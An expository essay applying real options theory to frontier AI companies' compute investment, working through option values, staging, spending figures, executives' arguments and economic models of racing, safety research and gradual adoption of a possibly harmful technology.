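# Real options and frontier AI investment: why firms keep spending under uncertainty, and what it means for racing and safety

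## Investment as an option: the ideas needed

Real options theory, a branch of corporate finance, treats an investment that is hard to undo as an option. A company has the right, but not the duty, to start, enlarge, pause or abandon a project, and it can use that right later, when it knows more. The standard examples are oil fields, power stations and drug research, where companies sink large sums long before they learn what the result will be worth. Frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that train the most capable models, are in much the same position. They sign contracts for computing capacity years ahead, when it is still very uncertain how much their models will earn and how dangerous they will be.

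The idea came out of a puzzle about why companies don't borrow as much as they can, given that they can deduct interest from their taxes. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, split a firm's value into the assets it already has and its opportunities to invest later on good terms. Myers argued that those opportunities work like call options. A call option is a contract that lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, or walk away if the share turns out to be worth less. For a firm, the exercise price is the money it would have to put in later, and it gets a factory or a product instead of a share. The answer to the puzzle is that a firm with heavy debts will pass up some good investments because too much of the gain would go to its creditors, so its owners do better to borrow less. Myers called the investment opportunities "real options" in the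 published version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), and the name stuck.

### What net present value leaves out

The usual test of an investment is its net present value (NPV), which is the expected gains minus the expected costs, with later sums discounted because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. If the NPV is positive, the textbook advice is to invest. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that this advice is wrong whenever a company cannot get its money back and could have put off the decision.

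Much business spending is irreversible in this sense. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, the owner can sell the plant only to other steel companies, and it has lost its value to them too. Computers are useful in many industries, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. A training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, is an extreme case because once a company has used the chip time and electricity, it has only the model left to sell.

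A hypothetical example, which ignores discounting, shows what the NPV test misses. A project costs 100 and next year will prove to be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chances. A company that commits today expects to own something worth 120, so the NPV is 20 and the textbook advice is to build. A company that waits a year will pay the 100 only if the project proves to be worth 180. It has an equal chance of gaining 80 or nothing, so waiting is worth 40. This is 20 more than the NPV of building today, and that difference is the option value of waiting.

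All of that difference comes from the bad outcome, in which the company that committed has paid 100 for something worth 60, while the company that waited has kept its money. If the first company could get its full 100 back in the bad year, committing would also be worth 40, and there would be no reason to wait. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the two possible values were 220 and 20, committing would still be worth 20, because the average is the same, but waiting would be worth 60 instead of 40.

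Pindyck says that a company which invests "kills" its option, and should count the lost option as part of the investment's cost. The value of that option can be large. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) contains simulations in which a company does best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

The example makes waiting look better in one respect, because the company loses nothing during the year. In a case Pindyck works through, waiting means losing a year of sales. A factory makes one widget a year forever, starting as soon as it is built. The price is $100 now, and next year it moves to $150 or $50 and stays there. With interest at 10 percent and a factory that costs $800, building now is worth $300 and waiting is worth $386. But if the factory costs less than about $642, the company should build immediately, because the lost sales outweigh the protection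 against a low price. If the company must build now or never, it has no option to wait, and the ordinary NPV test is correct. Much of the argument about AI investment is about how close the companies are to this last case.

### The options a frontier AI company can hold

Waiting is only one of the choices open to a company. *Real Options*, a primer by Trigeorgis, illustrates the main ones with an oil project whose numbers are close to those above. The project costs $104 million and will be worth either $180 million or $60 million in a year. Its NPV is minus $4 million, so the company should drop it under the textbook rule. A lease that lets the company defer the decision for a year makes the opportunity worth about $25 million, so the right to defer adds about $29 million. An AI company holds the same right when it can delay a training run and keep its money free in the meantime.

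A company can also invest in stages, deciding at each step whether to continue. This flexibility is not always worth much. In Trigeorgis's example, the company pays $44 million at once and $64.8 million a year later, and the freedom to skip the second payment adds less than $3 million. It adds so little because the project is still worth $60 million if the year goes badly, so walking away saves only $4.8 million. Staging is worthwhile when the early steps are cheap and the expensive ones come after the company learns more about the project's value.

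For AI companies, one form of staging is to rent before building. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has rented most of its capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that around the end of September 2026 Anthropic began signing purchase commitments and leases for data centers that partners will equip and run for it alone, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. By then it had seen several years of demand for its models, though it is unclear whether a commitment of this size still counts as a cautious next step.

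If a project goes well, a company may want to expand it. In the oil project, the right to enlarge the plant by half for another $40 million is worth $18.5 million. A growth option is similar: it is an investment that a company makes mainly because it makes later ones possible. Trigeorgis gives the example of a first-generation high-tech product that loses money on its own but gives the company the experience to make the second generation. A current AI model can be seen the same way, as something a company has to build before it can build the next one.

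AI chips differ most from a steel plant in the option to switch use. The same chips can often train a new model or answer customers' questions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool". *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes that phrase, along with the filing's warning that if the company's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them. The company has a lot of capacity to switch. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

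Last, a company can abandon a project, and perhaps recover something by selling or reletting what it bought. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, sells some of its capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each company therefore holds an option to leave, though not from the start. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the earliest date for notice at January 2027 on one SpaceX agreement and March 2027 on another.

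A future payment is an option only if the company can still decline to make it. Trigeorgis points out that a company that has promised to invest in three years' time has delayed its spending but gained no flexibility. Many compute commitments are like this. According to Forlini, Anthropic has signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, and Kahn notes that it must pay much of the money it has pledged to cloud providers even if it uses little of the capacity. The option value depends on when a company loses the right to decline, which can be years before it pays.

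### News that comes with time and news that a company must buy

In the base example, the news arrives next year whatever the company does. This fairly describes some of what an AI company does not know. Demand for its models, the price of chips and the rules governments will set all become clearer with time, even to a company that has spent nothing. The uncertainty about demand is considerable. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

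Nobody finds out whether a larger model will work until somebody trains it. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) used the term "technical uncertainty" for uncertainty about how difficult a project, such as a nuclear power plant, will be to complete. He distinguished it from uncertainty about prices and regulations, which change whether or not the company is building. He showed with an example of each that the two have opposite effects on the decision to start.

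When costs are technically uncertain, a project can be worth starting even if committing to finish it has a negative NPV. For example, suppose a project will pay 2.8 when it is finished. The first phase costs 1, and there is an even chance that this is enough. Otherwise a second phase is needed, at a cost of 4. The expected cost of finishing is 3, so the NPV is negative if the company always finishes. But a sensible company would never pay for the second phase, which costs more than the whole project brings in. It would pay 1 for an even chance at 2.8, for an expected net gain of 0.4. It should start right away, since it would learn nothing by waiting.

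The advice reverses when the uncertainty is about outside prices. For example, suppose a project will pay 3.2 and costs 3 today, but next year the cost is equally likely to be 2 or 4. Starting now gains 0.2, while waiting and building only if the cost falls gains 0.6 on average.

Suppose that in the base example, whether the project is worth 180 or 60 depends on whether a new training method works at large scale, and that only work on the project can reveal this. A company that waits a year learns nothing and still has a project worth 20. Suppose it instead spends 20 of the 100 on a first stage that shows whether the method works. If the method works, the company pays the other 80 and owns something worth 180. If it doesn't, the company stops, because it would be paying 80 for something worth 60. This plan is worth 30, which is more than the 20 from committing everything at once or waiting,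 but less than the 40 the company would get if it could learn the answer for free.

Real projects mix both kinds of uncertainty. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms competing for one patent. The patent's value drifts up and down regardless of what the firms do, while the discovery comes at random and only to a firm that has invested. The risk of being beaten to the patent reduces the value of waiting. One company's spending can also resolve another's technical uncertainty. When a rival releases a larger model and it works, everyone learns something about larger models.

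Progress in AI can be an outside event for one firm and partly the result of its own spending for another. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models an ordinary business that has no influence on that progress and is deciding whether to adopt AI. It can adopt the technology fully, wait, or run a small pilot that builds up its own skills. Tewari finds that more uncertainty about future models raises the value of both waiting and piloting but does not change the value of full adoption. The developers of those models differ from this business because their own spending produces much of the progress. Opinions about their investment differ because someone who thinks mainly about demand and regulation will tend to see uncertainty as a reason to hold back, while someone who thinks mainly about whether the next model will work will see it as a reason to go ahead.

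### Racing and safety work

A company races when it invests or releases a model earlier than it would if it had no rivals. Safety work is research, testing, security and delay meant to lower the chance that a model causes serious harm. A company cuts safety work when it does less of it than it would have chosen without commercial or competitive pressure. Racing and cutting safety work can each happen without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. A company that raises enough money can race and still pay for its safety work, and a company with no close rival may cut safety work just to save money.

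Whether a safety step is a delay or a cost depends on where its resources come from. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing capacity among research on more capable models, safety research and customers, with shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent in the starting case. Extra safety research is a delay if it takes capacity from capability research, because more capable models then arrive later. If it takes capacity from customers, the models arrive on schedule but customers get less service, which is a cost.

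In the model, a company's safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Knowledge gained early lowers the risk in every later month, and in that respect safety work is like any other investment. Delay alone has mixed effects. It gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, but the world also spends more months exposed to each level of capability.

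Gan's figures suggest that the investment could be a good one. In a scenario where full-speed development ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time, putting early safety research ahead of serving customers lowers that to 51 percent, with a loss of about two months' worth of customer service. Gan notes that these results follow from assumed risks, not estimates of the real ones. They do show why it matters whether a company sees a safety step as an investment or purely as a delay. A manager who sees only a delay will count the lost sales and competitive position but not the lower risk of catastrophe.

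Some safety work is an option in the full sense. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release spends a little to learn something, and the test is an option if the company can really stop afterward. Tewari, drawing on earlier work by Adner and Levinthal, writes that a real option differs from a mere sequence of decisions in having a credible right to act, a limited loss, and a later choice that is open in practice. A test whose result could not change the release date does not meet the last condition, so it has no option value, though it may still help the company prepare for trouble.

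The 180 and the 60 in the base example are values to the company, so they leave out losses that fall on others. In a shared catastrophe, where one developer causes a disaster that harms everyone, that omits most of the loss. A company can therefore calculate its option value of waiting correctly and still wait less than the rest of the world would want.

A call option on a share is a contract, so nobody but its holder can use it up. An AI company's chance to build the next model has no such protection, because rivals have much the same chance and may take it first. Those rivals may also hesitate for the same reasons the company does. If the company does not know what a more capable model will earn or what harm it might do, should that uncertainty make it spend sooner or wait?

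## The case that uncertainty is a reason to keep investing

One argument is that a company should invest sooner when it is uncertain, because it can resolve much of the uncertainty only by doing the work. If it stops, it may also lack the data centers and experience to act on good news later. If it invests in stages, it can lose only what it has spent so far, while a success could be worth many times as much. Greater uncertainty then makes the investment more valuable, because it raises the possible gain without raising the possible loss.

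### Learning by spending

The pilot plan, in which the company spends 20 to learn the project's value before deciding whether to pay the other 80, was worth 30 when that value was either 180 or 60. If the possible values are 220 and 20 instead, the plan is worth 50, while committing everything at once is still worth 20. The most the company can lose on the pilot is still 20. If the values are 140 and 20, committing everything at once has an NPV of minus 20 and the textbook advice is to drop the project, but the pilot plan is still worth 10.

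Investing in stages helps only if the pilot is cheap and accurate. If the first stage takes 40 or more of the 100, the company will finish the project even after bad news, so staging gains it nothing. If the first stage takes 20, the pilot's result must be right more than five times in six. Otherwise, the company would again do best to finish the project regardless of the result. An AI company's pilot might be a small training run that tests a new method before a much larger run, so the benefit of staging depends heavily on how well small runs predict large ones.

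Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when to keep paying for a project like this. Their project goes through a fixed series of stages, each of which costs money, and it pays out only at the end. The funder can stop at any point. As results come in, the estimate of the final benefit moves up or down and becomes less uncertain. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the estimate follows a normal distribution, and that its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the cost still to come. The funder should then continue if

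C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

Here C is the expected cost of finishing and μ is the current estimate of the benefit. Y is a normal variable with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the estimate. The right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases where Y is at least μ. Without uncertainty, this is the ordinary NPV rule.

Greater uncertainty sharply lowers the expected benefit needed to justify continuing a project. Suppose it will cost 100 to finish. Under the formula, the funder should continue if the expected benefit is above about 79 when the standard deviation is 50, or above about 30 when it is 100. At a standard deviation of about 125, the threshold reaches zero. The funder should then continue even a project with no expected benefit, because the next results might be very good and it can stop if they aren't.

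How promising a project must be to justify starting it depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. Roberts and Weitzman find that if cheap early stages resolve most of it, the funder should start even when prospects are very weak. If most of the uncertainty remains when most of the money has been spent, the rule for starting a large project is close to the ordinary NPV test. They cite two economists with opposite views on which pattern is more common in research, and they call their own assumption a compromise. The case for starting with weak prospects is therefore stronger for an AI company that learns most of what it needs from small experiments than for one that must build the data center and complete the full training run before it learns much.

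Some stages of a project provide information without bringing the project closer to completion. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of a seismic test, which costs little and shows an oil company whether drilling is likely to pay. They treat market research the same way, so the argument also covers spending to learn about demand. Part of the uncertainty about what customers will pay for a model comes from outside the company, but the company also learns a good deal about what they will pay by selling one.

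Pindyck put the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty into one equation, for a project whose value is known but whose cost isn't. The expected cost of finishing, K, changes over time according to

dK = −I dt + β(IK)^½ dz + γK dw

where I is the rate of spending, dz and dw are random shocks, and β and γ set their size. The first term is ordinary progress. The second is technical uncertainty, and it contains I, so it disappears when the company spends nothing. The third, outside uncertainty, does not contain I.

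The company should invest whenever K is below a critical level. Technical uncertainty raises this level, and outside uncertainty lowers it. In the cases Pindyck solves, the company should always either spend nothing or spend as fast as possible. That result depends on the form of the equation, and he notes that other forms would give rates in between.

### Opportunities that only early investors get

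Long lead times are part of the case for AI companies to buy growth options early. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $200 billion on its AI buildout in 2026. Its president, Ruth Porat, defended the spending in October by saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late." *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win* (Lake, 2026) reports that Porat traced today's spending to Google's 2016 decision to put AI first.

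*Strategic Growth Options* (Kulatilaka and Perotti, 1998) shows when greater uncertainty makes such an investment more attractive. In its model, a company that invests early can take better advantage of later growth, which either keeps rivals out or makes them settle for a smaller share. Its profits then rise more in a strong market than they fall in a weak one. For example, suppose the company would earn 40 in a market of size 100, 90 in a market of 150 and 10 in a market of 50. If the market is equally likely to be 150 or 50, the company earns 50 on average, more than the 40 it would earn if the market were certain to be 100.

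The result reverses if early investors gain only a weak advantage. People disagree about how strong that advantage is in AI. According to Lake, Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies expects cheaper open-source Chinese models to take market share, and the American boom to end in massive destruction of capital. If latecomers can take market share this way, investing early gives a firm little advantage, and more uncertainty becomes a reason to hold back. Kulatilaka and Perotti also found that systematic risk discourages this kind of investment. Investors can't remove this risk by holding many different shares, because it moves with the whole economy.

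Growth options are also hard to value, because the money comes at the end of a chain of decisions. Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, valued an energy software company built around AI by giving each milestone its own probability and payoff. They found most of the risk in the later steps. They valued only one company and did not check their valuation against an actual sale, but frontier developers are probably no easier to value.

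### What the spending figures imply

The companies' spending is some evidence of what they believe about those later steps. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital spending of the five firms that build most AI infrastructure, and asked how large a gain in productivity would justify it. Their figures, in billions of dollars, are:

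| Company | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The totals include some spending that has nothing to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Anthropic and OpenAI are not in the table, but part of the capacity is for them, and Amazon's figure for 2027 is based partly on commitments from both. The 2026 forecast is about 2.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), compared with a peak of about 1.5 percent for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. Alphabet has since raised its forecast for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, according to Lake.

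Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, so spending of $155 billion a year would be enough to maintain $620 billion of it. From 2024 through 2027, the five firms will spend a total of $2,452 billion. In the model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. Part of the money replaces worn-out equipment and the rest pays for growth, and the sums balance if productivity has risen by a factor of

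(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

Wachter and Wachter call a jump of this size a boom. They then ask what companies should do if another one may be coming. The companies have to choose their capital a year ahead, before they know. The chance of a boom raises the expected return on an extra unit of capital by a factor that Wachter and Wachter call the "boom option value":

Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p·e^((1−α)ξ)

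In this formula, p is the probability of a boom in the coming year. The size of the boom in logarithms, ξ, is 0.99 because e^0.99 is about 2.7. The capital share, α, measures how strongly output responds to extra capital and is one-third. With these values, a boom makes each unit of existing capital 1.93 times as productive. If p is one-half, Ω is halfway between 1 and 1.93, or about 1.47.

A higher expected return makes it worth adding capital until the return on the last unit falls back to what investors require. In the model, this multiplies the best amount of capital by Ω to the power of 1/(1−α), or about 1.78, raising it from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion for the five firms. To reach that amount, they would have to spend $1,715 billion in 2028, before finding out whether the boom was coming. Just replacing worn-out equipment that year would take about $417 billion.

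Most of this increase comes from expecting higher productivity, though. An even chance that productivity rises 2.7-fold or stays the same averages out to about 1.85 times its current level. If the companies were certain of that 1.85-fold rise, they would own about $3,080 billion of capital in the same model, slightly more than in the uncertain case. With the average held fixed, uncertainty therefore slightly reduces investment here. The model supports building ahead of an expected improvement, but not the stronger claim that uncertainty itself is a reason to build.

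The model also makes investment easy to reverse. Wachter and Wachter assume even odds of a boom in 2029 and again in 2030. If neither boom arrives, the best amount of capital falls to $1,763 billion, and in the simplest version of the model the companies can recover the full cost of the surplus. In the base example, waiting had value only because the company could not do this.

The even odds are an assumption too, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. These odds imply a 25 percent chance of no further boom by 2030, a 50 percent chance of one and a 25 percent chance of two. AI would then add about 5, 20 or 58 percent to GDP, respectively, by around 2030. Wachter and Wachter also estimate that if AI came to dominate the economy, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares would rise by about 3 percentage points. That rise reflects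 the systematic risk that Kulatilaka and Perotti warned about. If AI companies' required return rose from the model's 15 percent to 18 percent, the best amount of capital would fall by about a tenth.

The method can't show whether the companies are spending too much, because it assumes that their last dollar of investment breaks even. If they had mistakenly spent twice as much, it would give a boom of about 4.9 times. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and describe the 2.7 as the gain that managers believe has happened. They point to the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that didn't come. If the AI boom fails to appear, they write, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". The error could also go the other way, since timid managers or firms protecting a monopoly would invest less than the technology justifies. When Wachter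 and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm, they get 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, which probably reflects hopes of winning market share as well as beliefs about AI.

### The executives' argument

The people who approve this spending usually defend it by comparing the risk of investing too little with the risk of investing too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Axios' *Tech's AI message to Wall Street* (2024) reports that executives also expected to find other good uses for any data centers they didn't need.

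This is a reasonable argument if the two mistakes cost different amounts. Suppose a unit of capacity costs 100 and brings in 160 if customers want it. If they don't, the company can put it to another use worth 70. The company gains 60 or loses 30, so it should build if the chance of demand is above one in three. If the other use is worth only 10, the loss is 90, and the chance has to be above 60 percent. Executives who say that underinvesting is riskier are therefore making a claim about the resale or reuse value of their equipment as well as about demand.

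In 2026 executives have talked mostly about demand. Pichai said on a spring earnings call that Google's cloud revenue "would have been higher" with more computing power, according to the property data company CoStar. In February Amazon announced about $200 billion of spending for the year and predicted a "strong long-term return on invested capital", in an earnings release quoted by Wachter and Wachter. In April Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, denied that AI was over-hyped or in a bubble, at least in Amazon's case, according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*.

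Porat answered Wood by pointing to the shortage of capacity, saying it was "illogical" to accept that demand was so strong and still expect no return on meeting it. Alphabet's results give her some support. Lake reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its cloud revenue grew 82 percent to $24.8 billion and the cloud business's operating profit more than tripled to $8.8 billion. But Wood's prediction is about how cheaper competitors will affect prices, and a shortage today is little evidence of what prices will be when the new capacity opens. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $5.9 billion in the same quarter, its first negative quarter in more than 20 years as a public company. Its shares fell more than 6 percent the day after it raised its spending forecast in July, so investors were not entirely persuaded.

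The claim about reuse is weaker. According to Kiplinger, Pichai defended overinvesting partly on the grounds that infrastructure has a long useful life. This may be true of buildings and power connections, but Wachter and Wachter assume that servers and chips last about four years. At their rate of depreciation, equipment that sits idle for two years while demand catches up loses 44 percent of its value.

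Executives also have a strong incentive to sound confident about their own projects. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that his company would use all the computing capacity it was planning "very profitably", but that he was worried about everybody else's plans. If most companies think this way, each can believe that investing too little is the greater risk for itself, while the industry builds too much.

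A company that bets correctly on a technology may still not profit from it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025 that railroads and fiber networks often proved more valuable than their promoters expected, but that many builders took on too much debt and went out of business when demand paused. Wachter and Wachter also draw a comparison with American railroads. Owners eventually abandoned about 63 percent of the peak mileage, though that came decades after the construction boom, and GDP per person had nearly tripled during the railroad era. A company can't count gains to the wider economy as part of its option's payoff unless it expects to collect them.

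### How well the loss is limited

The strongest objection to this view is that a company's loss is limited only if it can stop. Suppose the company in the pilot example has signed a contract for the second stage and must pay a fee to cancel it. The company has an even chance of paying the fee, so the plan's value falls by half the fee. With a fee of 20, a quarter of the remaining cost, the plan is worth 20, the same as committing everything at the start. If the fee is any higher, finishing the project is cheaper than cancelling it, even after bad news.

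Supporters of continued investment can reply that most large companies have some ability to stop. They don't have to commit to every later stage at once, and capacity that one project no longer needs may be useful for another. That is a fair answer for a company that pays in stages, but it makes the case for investing depend on contracts and resale values, which differ a lot between companies.

The limit also applies only to the company's own money, not to harm to other people. A supporter could answer that people also learn whether a model is dangerous by building and testing it. This is a good argument for a small first stage but a much weaker one for the second, because by then the company already knows whether the model is dangerous.

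## The case for waiting or going in stages

The opposing view starts from information that arrives whether or not a company invests. When a company can delay an irreversible investment, more uncertainty that such information could resolve is a reason to wait until the project is worth well above its cost, and to take only small steps in the meantime. A similar argument applies to society, because a harm may be irreversible even if the company that caused it recovers all its money.

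### How far value must exceed cost

In the earlier examples, the company learned everything from one piece of news. In practice news keeps arriving, so a company that waits has to keep deciding whether to wait longer. McDonald and Siegel solved this problem in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, and Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made the solution standard. In the model, one company with no rivals can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. The option to invest never expires. V changes randomly over time, and its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its percentage change over a year.

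Because it never expires, the company faces the same choice whenever V returns to the same level. The best rule is therefore a fixed trigger, V*: invest the first time V reaches it. The company will then gain V* − I, though it doesn't know when. A dollar that it will receive on that unknown date is worth (V/V*)^β today, so the option is worth

(V* − I) × (V/V*)^β

A higher trigger brings a larger gain, but the company waits longer for it and may never get it. The exponent β measures the price of that delay. Raising the trigger by 1 percent lowers today's value of the eventual dollar by about β percent. It also raises the gain, by V*/(V* − I) percent. The company should keep raising the trigger until these two effects are equal, which gives

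V* = β/(β − 1) × I

If the company is neutral about risk and expects no growth in V, then β is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) = r

where r is the interest rate. This condition makes the option's value grow at the rate of interest, on average, while the company waits. An asset that pays no income has to do this to be worth holding.

With an interest rate of 5 percent and volatility of 20 percent, β is about 2.16 and the trigger is 1.86 times the cost. At 40 percent volatility, β falls to about 1.44 and the trigger rises to 3.3 times the cost. A company that could build a data center for $10 billion should therefore wait until the data center is worth $18.6 billion in the first case and $33 billion in the second. Under the NPV test, it would build at any value over $10 billion. Neither volatility is extreme. McDonald and Siegel note that the stock market as a whole has a volatility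 of about 20 percent, and Pindyck writes that single projects in volatile markets can easily exceed 30 percent.

Waiting can also mean never investing. If the data center's value today equals its cost, the chance that its value ever reaches the trigger is 54 percent at the lower volatility and 30 percent at the higher one. Building today would have an NPV of zero, but at the lower volatility the right to build is still worth about $2.25 billion.

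The trigger falls when waiting loses more of the project's value. If V is likely to shrink by 5 percent a year, perhaps because competitors are slowly gearing up, the trigger at 20 percent volatility is 1.32 times the cost. If V is likely to shrink by 25 percent a year, the trigger is only 1.08 times the cost. A project may also suddenly become worthless, for example if somebody else releases a better version of the product. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a 10 percent yearly chance of this has the same effect as adding ten percentage points to the interest rate, and lowers the trigger to 1.44. These adjustments treat competition as a steady background risk and leave out rivals who watch the company and respond to it.

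Sudden changes of this kind are common in AI. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) adds random jumps to a real options model of one actor's investment in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The size and frequency of the jumps determine how much time and money the investor should put in, and the amounts may be too large for most private entrepreneurs. *Investing in Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024) uses the same type of model to examine how long firms would have to fund research before inventing AGI. That question is more relevant to a small company than to one that can raise tens of billions of dollars.

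Heavy spending does not prove that AI companies ignore the trigger, because outsiders can see what a project costs but not what the company thinks it is worth. A company that expects a data center to be worth four times its cost can build at once and still follow the rule.

### Harm that nobody can undo

McDonald and Siegel begin their paper with a government that is thinking of building a canal through the Everglades, a wetland in Florida. The government can always build the canal later, but once it does, it can't restore the wetland. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* had made this argument in 1974. They showed that when a decision-maker will learn more later, the flexibility lost by taking an irreversible step counts against taking it, even for a government that is neutral about risk.

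For example, suppose a government could build a canal that would destroy a wetland. The canal would bring in 10 in its first year and a total of 20 after that. Within the year, people will learn whether the wetland is worth 50 to them or nothing, with equal chances. Building now brings in 30 and destroys something worth 25 on average, so the canal passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by 5. If the government waits, it gives up the first 10 but builds only if the wetland turns out to be worthless. That gives it an even chance of gaining 20, so waiting is worth 10 on average, twice as much as building now.

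For AI, this separates irreversible investment from irreversible harm, which people often confuse. A company that could resell its chips at full price would have no financial reason to wait, but society would still have a reason to wait if the company's model might do permanent harm. Conversely, a company can lose billions on a data center that nobody needs without harming anyone but its investors and lenders.

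Waiting also does irreversible harm, because people die of diseases that better technology might have cured. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes this argument about AI far more capable than people, and finds it plausible that people alive today would live longer on average if such AI arrived reasonably soon, even on very pessimistic assumptions about the chance of disaster. In the canal example, these deaths correspond to a larger loss in the first year. If waiting cost more than 15 instead of 10, the government should build now. The paper's argument is about the life expectancy of existing people, so someone who also cares about later generations would give more weight to a disaster that ended humanity.

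### Gradual adoption of a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the social argument to a whole economy. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Some sectors that have switched then cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

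In their main numerical example, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − N)/(ρ − g_N)]

The left-hand side is the extra output from switching, where N is the sector's output with the new technology and O its output with the old one. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance that a dangerous technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the yearly loss to a stuck sector, which is the old output plus the amount by which the yearly damage D exceeds the new output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g converts this growing yearly loss into a value today.

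Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have switched to the technology cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the discount rate is 4 percent, and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

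A technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, because a permanent loss would grow faster too. A loss that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, but $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. A short delay costs little because most of the benefits lie far in the future. With the slower growth rate and the starting probability of damage, a sector where the damage would be three times output should switch only if the new technology is already about 4.4 times as productive as the old one. With the faster rate, it should not switch at any level of productivity until that probability has fallen.

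This result depends on strong assumptions. Growth of 3.8 percent is very close to the 4 percent discount rate, which makes distant losses very large. The damage also has to grow with the technology and exceed its output. For sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner. The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrative. The case for going gradually is stronger because it holds in both versions of the model.

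Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A sector like that should be among the last to adopt but may be among the first if left to itself.

### The reply that people learn from use

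That model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. Joshua Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for delay rests on this assumption. Gans calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where society discovers harms only when people use the technology.

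The comparison uses two periods. A planner chooses the level of AI adoption in the first period, as a share of full adoption. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share. Suppose full adoption brings benefits of 1 per period and does damage of 4 per period if AI is harmful, with both benefits and damage counting for 10 percent less in the second period. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if the probability of harm, μ, was below 25 percent.

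Suppose the planner can learn from use and can reverse the decision. Full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 4μ in the first period. It adds 0.9 × (1 − μ) in the second, because the planner stops if harm appears. The total is positive whenever μ is below about 39 percent. A planner who puts the risk at 30 percent should therefore adopt AI everywhere, accepting an expected loss in the first period to learn whether harm appears. If the learning came from lab research instead of use, the planner would not have this reason to adopt early.

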